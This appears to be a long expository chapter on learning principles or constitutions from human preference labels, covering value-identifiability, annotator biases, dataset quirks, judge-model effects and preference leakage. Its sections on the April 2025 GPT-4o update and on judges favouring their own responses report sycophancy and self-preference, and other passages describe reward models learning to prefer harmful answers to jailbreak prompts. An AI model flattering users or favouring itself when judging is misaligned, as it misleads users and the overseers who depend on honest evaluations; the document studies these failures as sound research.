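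Suppose $(p, R)$ is the explanation of a person's behaviour that most people would consider correct. Then $(-p, -R)$, in which the person has the opposite values and pursues them backwards, also fits the behaviour, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program. An annotator who hates accuracy, tries to avoid it, and gets every choice the wrong way round is therefore about as simple to describe as one who wants accuracy and looks for it in long answers. Findeis and colleagues changed the choices when they reversed the AlpacaEval labels, whereas this reversal changes the values and leaves every choice the same.

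### How far the simplicity result goes

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and argue informally, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A sensible account of them would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd explanations need no such details. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

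All of this suggests that the sensible explanation is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour. If people's choices really do arise from values combined with mistakes, that program might also combine values with mistakes. The sensible explanation could then be the simplest, but it would be shorter than the absurd ones by only a few short instructions, and a different programming language could erase that difference.

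Choosing between equivalent explanations of the same preferences matters once someone uses induced principles as a reward, because a system trained to satisfy $R$ will behave very differently from one trained to satisfy $-R$. One might object that the argument proves too much, since physicists can rewrite any law of nature in equivalent forms and nobody concludes that physics is impossible. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on the paper, makes this comparison. If two physical theories make identical predictions for all possible data, it doesn't matter in practice which one is right. That is a fair defence of induced principles when they are used only to predict labels.

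Nobody seriously believes that annotators hate accuracy, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this confidence can't have come from the choices alone. People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. To infer values from choices, researchers therefore have to decide which assumptions to add and work out how much each one helps.

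### What assumptions about annotators buy

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested several assumptions on simulated agents in small grid mazes. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. A program inferred the agents' planner and rewards from their behavior, then planned a route using the inferred rewards. Its score was the true reward earned on that route, as a share of the maximum possible.

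They first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar mazes. This makes the problem easier but doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, since an agent could have the opposite goals and pursue them backwards in every maze. So they also assumed that agents are close to rational, and trained the program on perfect planners before it saw any real behaviour. The program then earned 86% of the possible reward on average, compared with about 3% without this initial training.

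Shah and colleagues also tested how well each version predicted an agent's moves after they had changed the walls of the maze, which is a kind of held-out test. For the agent that planned perfectly, the results were:

| What the program started from | Moves predicted in new mazes | Possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption that the agent is rational | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| A planner trained to be near-rational | 63.6% | 88.5% |
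| An exact model of rational planning | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The version that predicted best learned almost nothing about the agent's values. The figure in the bottom row may be low because several moves are often equally good, and a program can easily pick a different one from the agent. The experiment used toy mazes, so the ranking may not carry over to preference labels. But because the true values were known, it could show that better prediction does not guarantee better recovery of values.

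Researchers can also assume that they already know what people want in some tasks. The program can then learn how agents go wrong in those tasks and correct for the same errors elsewhere. This approach earned 90% on average. Researchers collecting preference labels could include arithmetic questions and assume that annotators want the right answer. If annotators often preferred long wrong answers to short right ones, length would evidently be misleading them. A researcher could then discount their preference for length on other questions too, but only by assuming that they judge essays the way they judge sums. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

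The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) use the same idea in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. They imagine a woman who bets on coin flips. After three heads in a row, she accepts lower stakes to bet on tails. If she simply wants more money, she must believe that tails is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy. Also after three heads, she prefers a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Because she believes tails is more likely, she is giving up a piece of fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of oranges, so she must like oranges more than apples. Without knowing about her mistaken belief, we might conclude from this choice that she wants less fruit.

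### Building known biases into the model

Psychologists have documented many human biases, so a researcher can also write some of them into the planner from the start. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

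Their own model allows for false beliefs and for temptation, where a nearby reward can outweigh a better one further away. They gave it three episodes in which an agent chose a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts, while theirs gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. In a related experiment, people who saw an agent head for the café but end up in the donut shop also favoured temptation as the explanation.

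A probability of 59% is inconclusive, and it depends on the prior probability the model assigns to random errors. The method can also detect only the biases that someone has built into it. Shah and colleagues describe a student who plans to finish a paper early, underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A model that includes temptation but not bad planning might infer that the student enjoys working through the night.

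For preference labels, this approach would mean adding a term for length bias and subtracting its effect, which requires first deciding that length is a bias. If the annotators were students who wanted worked explanations, the correction would remove something they valued. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that the labels can't settle such disputes, because anyone can redescribe a mistake as a taste. For example, the gambler may just enjoy betting on tails after three heads. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer to explain her bets as mistakes because that explanation makes more psychological sense and predicts what she will do in new situations.

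### Evidence other than choices

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which a choice doesn't reveal the motive behind it, but other evidence could. Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win his money and think that her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. These motives are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which motive she had. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was high, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was low. Even then, someone reading the code would have to trust that a variable named "probability of winning" really represents that probability.

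Researchers can't directly inspect how an annotator makes a choice, but they can ask for reasons. Suppose an annotator picks a long, inaccurate answer and writes "this one gets the facts right". The label fits both explanations of the preference for length, but the comment strongly favours the mistaken belief. NVIDIA's annotators wrote short justifications like this. People do misreport their motives, so assuming that an annotator is sincere and self-aware is still a normative assumption, though a weaker one than assuming that every choice expresses a value.

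Stated reasons also help when attributes are correlated. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) compares a method that learns from stated reasons with two baselines. With more preference data, that method kept improving while the baselines improved only slightly, which the paper explains by their growing reliance on misleading features.

Measures of well-being offer another kind of evidence, and they can matter even if annotators make no mistakes. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that no number of observed choices can reveal by itself which situations make people better off. One reason is that the available options can affect how people feel about the one they take. Someone might be happiest when only an apple is available, less happy eating candy when both are available, and least happy choosing the apple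 over the candy.

A preference pair shows a user two responses, whereas an assistant normally gives one. A user might pick a flattering response over a candid one because turning down praise is unpleasant, yet be better off with an assistant that only offered the candid response. The label records the user's choice but provides no evidence about which kind of response would leave them better off. To learn that, researchers would have to give each person only one kind of response and find out how they fared.

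### Principles that nobody holds

So far we have assumed that all the annotators have the same values. But most datasets pool labels from many people, so there may be no single set of values to find. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the data a model learns from, including who the annotator was and which instructions they had.

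Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Users rate its answers, and most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, including the information brings an average gain of $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, but 80% of the labels will favor leaving it out. If the low-income students gained only 2, the average would be a loss of 0.4, but the labels would be the same. The paper proves that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify which option is better on average.

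Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a standard reward model instead ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a score named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that this holds exactly only with unlimited comparisons and a perfectly flexible model, so real reward models will approximate this ranking.

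The Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels shows the effect of pooling. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of labels and on both combined, then gave them pairs of responses to *jailbreak* prompts, which are meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response for 52% of the prompts, and the one trained on harmlessness labels did so for 4%. The model trained on both did so for 25%, which reflects neither set of instructions. The estimated share of the variation in people's ratings that the text itself could explain was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but only 0.53 for the two together.

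The theorem concerns reward models, but pooling can also mislead methods that select principles by how often they agree with the pooled labels. Suppose a third of annotators care only about accuracy, a third only about friendliness and a third only about brevity, and that these three qualities are unrelated across pairs. "Choose the more accurate response" matches every label from the first group and half of the rest, for a score of 67%. The equivalent principles for friendliness and brevity also score 67%. But "choose the response that is better on at least two of the three" scores 75%, so the best principle on the held-out test is one that no annotator followed. *AllotNet* (2026) raises the same worry that a single reward fitted to many cultures' moral judgements on humanitarian aid could return a rule that none of them holds.

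Anonymous labels may not reveal that this has happened. The pooled labels would look the same if every annotator valued all three qualities equally and picked the response that was better on two of them only two-thirds of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices from a mixed group do not identify the types of annotator in it, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. A ranking links several choices by one person, so it would reveal an annotator who always puts accuracy first.

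Annotators can also differ in which prompts they label. On sites such as Arena, people judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and like answers full of technical detail. A language model might induce the principle "use precise clinical terms for medical questions" from their labels. Although this would describe the experts' preferences correctly, following it would produce poor answers for a worried parent.

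Annotators who follow the same instruction may judge different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Checking whether people repeat their own judgements won't reveal this, because each person may be consistent. Other annotators may have no real opinion and answer because the task requires it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

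## Quirks found in real preference datasets

Labels alone can't show that a regularity is a quirk, so someone has to examine what the labels reward. Researchers first examined regularities they already suspected. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) investigated length, and later papers treat a preference for longer responses as common knowledge. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2024) studied assertiveness, and Findeis and colleagues cite it for the finding that annotators sometimes favour assertive answers over truthful ones. Such studies usually need specially collected data or a bias that a program can easily measure, such as a preference for higher word counts. Induction can search an existing dataset for regularities nobody had suspected.

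### Length, lists and neutrality

Findeis and colleagues used ICAI for such a search. They generated and tested 400 candidate principles on 1,000 preference pairs, half from PRISM and half from Arena, and manually selected the principles that looked like problematic biases. Most of these matched the labels well, but they also kept some that applied to few pairs. They then tested the selected principles on 7,490 pairs from PRISM, 5,115 from Arena and all 648 from AlpacaEval. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, did all the generating and judging.

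The table gives each principle's accuracy, with the share of pairs to which the judge model found it relevant in brackets.

| Response that the principle favours | PRISM | Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that is too long | 57.7% (96.9%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| One that repeats itself | 35.1% (3.0%) | 39.7% (12.8%) | 44.7% (7.3%) |
| One with a numbered list | 71.6% (17.7%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
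| One that takes a definitive stance, with no nuance | 49.1% (31.2%) | 57.1% (11.4%) | 58.6% (10.8%) |
| One that puts neutrality ahead of information | 58.0% (46.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |

The length principle did clearly better than chance on Arena and PRISM, even though PRISM's creators had told the models to keep their responses short. On AlpacaEval, its difference from chance was within the margin of error.

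The original wording of that principle, "overly lengthy and lacks brevity", makes annotators look worse than the data warrants. It is unlikely that 97% of pairs contain an overly long response, so GPT-4o-mini probably just picked the longer one. A principle favouring the "more concise and structured" response scored 42.9% on Arena and 42.7% on PRISM, almost exactly the reverse of the original principle's results. When the judge model found redundant information, annotators usually chose the other response. This result comes from only about 650 Arena pairs and 225 PRISM pairs, but it is well beyond chance on both. Annotators seem to favour longer responses without favouring padding, perhaps because longer responses tend to contain more of what they wanted.

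Numbered lists predicted the labels much better than length did, but in fewer pairs. Under ICAI's ranking by correct minus incorrect votes, length would still rank higher on PRISM, with a net gain of about 15 matches per 100 pairs against 8 for lists. A weak quirk that applies to almost every pair can therefore be chosen for the constitution ahead of a strong one that applies less often.

Neutrality made a response more likely to be preferred on PRISM and less likely on Arena. PRISM's annotators often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, where many people would defend a preference for neutral answers. The AlpacaEval figure comes from about 14 pairs, too few to support a conclusion.

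The evidence on assertiveness is thinner. The principle favouring a definitive stance beat chance on Arena, made no difference on PRISM, and applied to only about 70 AlpacaEval pairs. Findeis and colleagues suggest that annotators may have been reacting against language models' frequent hedging, which would be a sensible reason for the preference. They also call the bias notably common in political contexts, but their figures don't support this. Principles favouring a lack of nuance or neutrality on political matters scored about 49% to 50% on Arena and 39% to 44% on PRISM.

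The team chose these principles because they looked like biases, so the results don't measure what share of induced principles are quirks. They do show that such principles can pass a test on thousands of further pairs.

### What the responses allow annotators to prefer

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched more widely in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applying their sparse-autoencoder method to seven datasets: Arena, PRISM, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture, and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. They first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. This excluded many of the cases in which annotators had the best chance to reward accuracy, so the results may make the labels look more superficial than they are.

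Annotators can express preferences only about things that vary between the responses. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction to start conversations about values. But PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic, while Community Alignment's differed in content, such as luxury or budget recommendations and optimism or criticism. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the responses were produced. PRISM's came from 21 language models, whereas for Community Alignment one model wrote four responses with "diverse values". Even if the same people had labelled both datasets, the two sets of induced principles would probably have been very different.

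For each feature, the team estimated the difference in a response's chance of winning between when only it has the feature and when only its rival does, holding length constant. An effect of −34 percentage points means that the response with the feature wins roughly 33% of such pairs and its rival wins 67%.

Annotators in Community Alignment tended to reject responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the request. One user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, and the rejected response told them to put sustainability first and consider renting. Another wanted to build a website and got advice about its environmental impact. A language model could easily turn this pattern into the principle "avoid talking about the environment", even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as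 politically centrist or left-leaning.

The pattern arose because the model had inserted a "value" into answers where it didn't belong, and annotators apparently rejected the irrelevant advice, with good reason. The effect also varied with the annotators' politics and country, so irrelevance may not explain all of it. Still, the principle about the environment would misstate why most annotators chose as they did, even though it would predict held-out labels. It would also penalise a good answer to someone who had asked how to cut their carbon emissions.

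### Agreement and conflict between datasets

Annotators across the datasets preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists had an effect of −48 points, the largest in that dataset. The preference for lists may be more than a quirk, since one annotator explained that the format made a cycling route easier to read and understand. The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, so the choice is partly a matter of taste, and a single principle in favour of lists would misrepresent that minority.

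Other annotators in that dataset also explained their choices, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features their method found. Of these explanations, 60.4% mentioned at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This suggests that annotators consciously noticed many of the features that predicted their choices. It is weaker evidence that they endorsed those features, because an explanation counted as a match even if it pointed in the opposite direction.

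The team compared five of the datasets directly by having a language model look for the same features in 10,000 random pairs from each. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely in the Anthropic data. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against it. Responses that took a critical stance and emphasised harms did well on Reddit but badly in Community Alignment.

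Some of these differences are reasonable, since a joke may be welcome on a forum but annoying from an assistant. But a principle induced from one dataset rarely includes the setting that made it appropriate. Developers also often mix preference datasets for training, and opposite preferences may then cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

The Anthropic data contains another sensible preference that could become a bad rule. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly had an effect of −14 points. Annotators may have wanted a useful answer where one was possible, but a model could learn to sound certain whether or not its answer is well supported. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applies the same approach to six datasets, also lists a dislike of uncertainty and follow-up questions among the preferences that could lead to undesirable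 behaviour.

### Votes against refusals

The datasets conflict most seriously over harmful requests. Complying with them had an effect of −14 points in the Anthropic data and −34 in PKU-SafeRLHF. On Arena, refusing a request had an effect of −31 points, the largest in the dataset. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that the losing response had usually refused a toxic request, while the winning one had often produced unsafe content.

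Voters also disliked responses that avoided sexual descriptions, with an effect of −14 points. The effect persisted after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so annoyance at refusals can't fully explain it.

Arena voters write their own prompts, and someone who asks for explicit content presumably wants it. "Prefer the response that complies" may therefore accurately describe what many voters cared about. It is a quirk only if other people the assistant serves would not endorse it, and even they might agree with the voters in some cases. The paper's examples include a story hinting at bestiality, but also a fictional interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers, which many readers would accept as dark humour.

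The researchers then tested whether correcting these labels would make a trained model safer. They reversed up to 1,000 of the labels on which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the result. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 reversed. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original labels had learned to prefer the wrong answers. Changes in performance on other skills, including maths and following instructions, were within the margin of error.

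Reversing the same 1,000 labels also changed the model rankings computed from Arena's votes. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The safety gain is strong evidence that a fairly small set of votes was harming safety as RewardBench 2 defines it. It doesn't independently prove that the model should have refused each request, because the benchmark and the researchers both assumed that refusing was right.

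### Exposing a quirk or passing it on

Induction could have turned any of these regularities into a principle for training a model. It can also put them into words that people can read and object to, which Findeis and colleagues count in the method's favour. An ordinary reward model may learn the same bias from the same data, but there it is hidden among millions of parameters, whereas a user can delete a bad principle from a constitution or filter the data that produced it.

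This advantage depends on somebody reading the principles. In the ICAI bias study, the researchers had to pick out the suspicious ones themselves. OpenRubrics and similar pipelines produce far more rubrics than anyone is likely to read, so a quirk in the labels can reach the trained model unnoticed.

A principle's wording also has to reveal the problem. Movva and colleagues ran ICAI on five of their datasets and compared its top ten principles for each with their own top ten features. Of ICAI's 50 principles, 28 significantly predicted the labels after controlling for length and for one another, compared with 43 of the 50 features. None of ICAI's principles for Arena mentioned the dislike of refusals or the preference for Markdown formatting. One favoured a response that "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity".

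Hardly anyone would object to that principle. But a response that refuses a harmful request doesn't address it, so a judge model applying the principle might well choose the harmful response. A person could read the constitution carefully, approve it, and still pass along the preference that the relabelling experiment had to correct. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, who also note that the two can complement each other, with ICAI finding broader principles and their method finding more specific patterns.

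Some quirks may also be missing from the list. Findeis and colleagues found no direct sign of gender or minority bias in their constitutions, but think this is probably because their datasets were small and their method favours broadly applicable principles. The sparse-autoencoder features are incomplete too. In predicting labels, they achieved 93% of a reward model's improvement over chance on Arena but only 30% on the Anthropic data, so most of what the reward model had learned there was missing from the readable list.

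Quirks found this way are therefore a reason to use induction to audit preference data, and to check the induced principles before using them as rewards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure at OpenAI shows how a quirk in user feedback can get through testing, although it involved trained reward signals, not an induced constitution, and much of the feedback was ratings of single responses instead of preference pairs. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

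The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. It did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two posts on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

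Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured it either. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

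The A/B tests shared a weakness with held-out agreement. OpenAI judged them by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was partly testing the update on the same kind of approval it had added to training. Testing more users would have made the result more precise without showing whether they approved of good advice or flattery. The testers' impressions provided different evidence. A comparison with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, could also provide it, since the Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

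OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good.

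## How much of the score belongs to the judge model

When two principles in a constitution favour different responses, the constitution doesn't specify which one takes priority. A vaguely worded principle may not settle which response satisfies it better. The judge model fills these gaps from its own training, so held-out agreement measures the constitution and the judge together.

### Three principles and one pair

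In an invented example, someone asks why their bread dough hasn't risen. Response A is "Your kitchen is too cold. Put the dough somewhere warm for an hour." Response B lists three possible causes (a cold room, old yeast and too much salt) and explains how to check for each. The constitution contains three principles, shown here with their accuracy on the training pairs:

- Select the more concise response (54%).
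- Select the response with the more practical advice (58%).
- Select the response that does not overstate its certainty (66%).

The principle about concision favours A, and the one about certainty favours B. The one about practical advice could favour either, since A offers one thing to do now and B offers three checks. Under a majority vote, the choice depends on which reading of "practical" the model applies. A *priority vote*, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, picks B on either reading. A judge model that reads the whole list could pick A or B, and we couldn't tell from its answer which principle decided it. If the annotator preferred B, the same constitution could produce a match or a miss.

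### Discoverer, voter and executor

Clifford and colleagues separate three jobs in this process. A *discoverer* proposes principles from labelled pairs. A second model applies each principle to each pair and either votes for one response or marks the principle as not applicable. They call this model the annotator, but *voter* avoids confusion with the people or models that gave the original labels. An *executor* then chooses one response from each pair. It can be a judge model that reads the constitution or a fixed rule that combines the votes.

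Across three datasets and six language models, a judge model and a majority vote using the same ICAI principles picked the same response in 73.4% of test pairs on average. Since the judge matched 64.5% of the labels and the majority vote 60.7%, they would have agreed on only about 53% of pairs if their mistakes had been unrelated. The extra agreement therefore comes from something they share, which could be the principles or the biases of the language models behind both.

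On the 26.6% of pairs where they disagreed, exactly one of them matched the label. The judge finished 3.8 points ahead, so it must have matched the label on about 57% of these pairs. Its unwritten way of combining the principles changed more than a quarter of the choices but only slightly improved agreement with the labels.

With the rewritten principles of ICAI+, the two executors agreed on 78.4% of pairs, and the judge's lead shrank to about one point. Many of these principles include exceptions, such as preferring specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity", which explicitly settle some conflicts. Clifford and colleagues conclude that the judge adds less when the principles are rewritten.

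Another reason may be that the rewritten principles apply more often. With DeepSeek v3.1 on Arena, for example, the average principle covered 25% of test pairs before the rewrite and 55% after. To apply a broad principle such as "provides accurate and complete information", the voter has to give something close to an overall verdict, which the judge gives anyway. The last step, a majority vote, is visible, but a language model still decides each vote.

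Clifford and colleagues also trained decision trees on the votes. With ICAI's principles, the trees matched only 58.0% of labels. One likely reason is that a tree needs many endpoints to count votes. Suppose an odd number $d$ of principles all apply to a pair. Any branch that ends in "choose A" must have checked at least $(d+1)/2$ votes for A, or the unchecked votes could overturn the result. A tree therefore needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to reproduce a majority vote exactly. With 29 principles that is 16,384, which is far too many for anyone to read.

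### The same principle in different models

The votes depend on which model casts them. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same sample of 60 ICAI principles. When two models both judged a principle applicable, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time. A single model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time on repeated runs, even with the randomness setting at zero. The paper's introduction gives the cross-model figure as 73.0%, but its detailed results show that this number is for the rewritten ICAI+ principles. Rewriting therefore barely changed how often different models agreed.

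Agreement varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others on only 65% to 67% of votes. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on 78% to 80%, nearly as often as the average model agreed with itself. More capable models may interpret the wording more accurately, or their preferences may just be more similar.

Findeis and colleagues tested whether a constitution still works when another company's model applies it. They took the constitution written by GPT-4o that had scored best on the training pairs in their experiment with reversed AlpacaEval labels. They then gave it to two of Anthropic's Claude models and scored the models on the test pairs.

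| Model applying the constitution | Agreement without it | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.2% | 58.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.9% | 59.7% |

The constitution's wording clearly carried information, since it raised Opus's agreement by almost 35 points. But GPT-4o, which wrote the constitution, gained almost 44 points. In the main experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained less than four points from GPT-4o's constitutions, reaching only 39.5%. The test with Opus covers one constitution and 65 pairs, and reversed labels are a special case, because a model can gain a lot just by switching to the worse response.

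### What the judge can do alone

Reversed labels set the judge's preferences against the constitution. On ordinary data the two usually point the same way, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Suppose a constitution settles a share $s$ of pairs and matches the label on a share $a$ of those. On the rest, the judge follows its own preferences and matches the label on a share $b$. The score is then

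$$sa + (1-s)\,b$$

If the constitution settles 20% of pairs with 65% accuracy, and the judge's own preferences are 70% accurate on the rest, the score is 69%. The constitution contributes 3 of the 19 points above chance, and the judge contributes 16. The same constitution would score 53% if a coin flip replaced the judge's preferences.

Something like this probably happened in the run with DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, where half of the selected ICAI principles applied to none of the test pairs. With the same constitution, the majority vote scored 61.7% and the judge model scored 68.0%, the highest of the six ICAI runs on that dataset. The ranking is uncertain with only 128 test pairs, but principles that rarely apply can't explain much of that score. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge's "implicit policy".

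The judge's instructions affect how much it can rely on its own judgment. Clifford and colleagues asked the judge which response is "better overall" based on the principles. Findeis and colleagues told the judge to choose at random if no rule applied, yet they describe their main prompt as relying on the model's learned knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps. For individual users and demographic groups, they used a stricter prompt that told the judge not to follow its own opinion. The judge may not obey that instruction, so a baseline without principles is still necessary. When the constitution and the judge favour the same response, even that baseline can't show which of them produced the match.

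The judge may also have seen the test labels during training. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes this risk in the evaluation of search systems, where language models may have trained on public test collections. AlpacaEval and many Arena votes are public too. A researcher can keep test pairs away from the discoverer, but usually can't find out whether the judge was trained on them. Newly collected labels avoid this problem.

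### When a model supplied the labels

In UltraFeedback, even the labels came from GPT-4. If related models then induce and apply the principles, the whole process can reflect the preferences of one model family. Suppose GPT-4 favours answers with headings. A related discoverer may describe those answers as "well organised", and a related judge may look for headings when it applies that principle. Agreement would be high, and the principles might even correctly describe the preferences behind the labels, but those preferences would be GPT-4's.

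In the PReMISE comparison, judges without a rubric matched more than 80% of UltraFeedback's model-generated labels but only about 60% of Arena's expert votes. This could be because the judges share standards with the model that labeled UltraFeedback, or because UltraFeedback's pairs are easier.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how such tastes spread from one model to another. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers trained "student" models on each set of answers, then had the three teacher models judge the students against each other. For each pair of students, they calculated the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. If a student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and its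 leakage is 20%, since 60 is 20% more than 50. The pair's leakage score is the average for the two students.

The researchers then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
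| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

These students learned from complete answers, so they could pick up their teacher's style. When Li and colleagues instead trained students on the teachers' labels for pairs of answers, leakage fell to 5.2%. This second setup is closer to what happens with UltraFeedback's labels, and the result suggests that labels alone pass on less of a model's preferences than its writing does. Neither experiment involved induced principles, so we still don't know how large the effect on a constitution's score is.

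Judges were no better than chance at recognising their own student models' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased towards a related model would not help much. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting roughly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini.

### Self-preference under explicit criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges favour their own responses even on criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a given test. They counted how often judges passed a response on a criterion it had failed. The ratio of a judge's error rate on its own responses to its error rate on unrelated models' responses measures self-preference, with 1 meaning none.

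On the coding benchmark, most of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall, so its ratio compares small error rates. On the instruction-following benchmark, nearly all the ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were significantly above 1.

The effect on scores was easier to see in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria written by people. After correction for general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself nearly 5 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points higher. Llama 4 Maverick did not favour itself. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was considerably worse when judges compared two responses directly, which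 is how researchers usually measure held-out agreement.

Self-preference can raise or lower that agreement, depending on who gave the labels. In pairs where one response comes from the judge's own model family, an AI annotator and the judge might each pick that response 80% of the time. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of these pairs without any principles. If human annotators picked that response only half the time, the same judge would agree with them on 50%.

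Part of this favouritism may come from familiarity. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that every model family tested got extra support from the judge in its own family. Responses from a judge's own family were also more predictable to it, with each word or word fragment getting about twice the probability, on average, as in other families' responses. Accounting for this predictability reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%, but a significant part remained.

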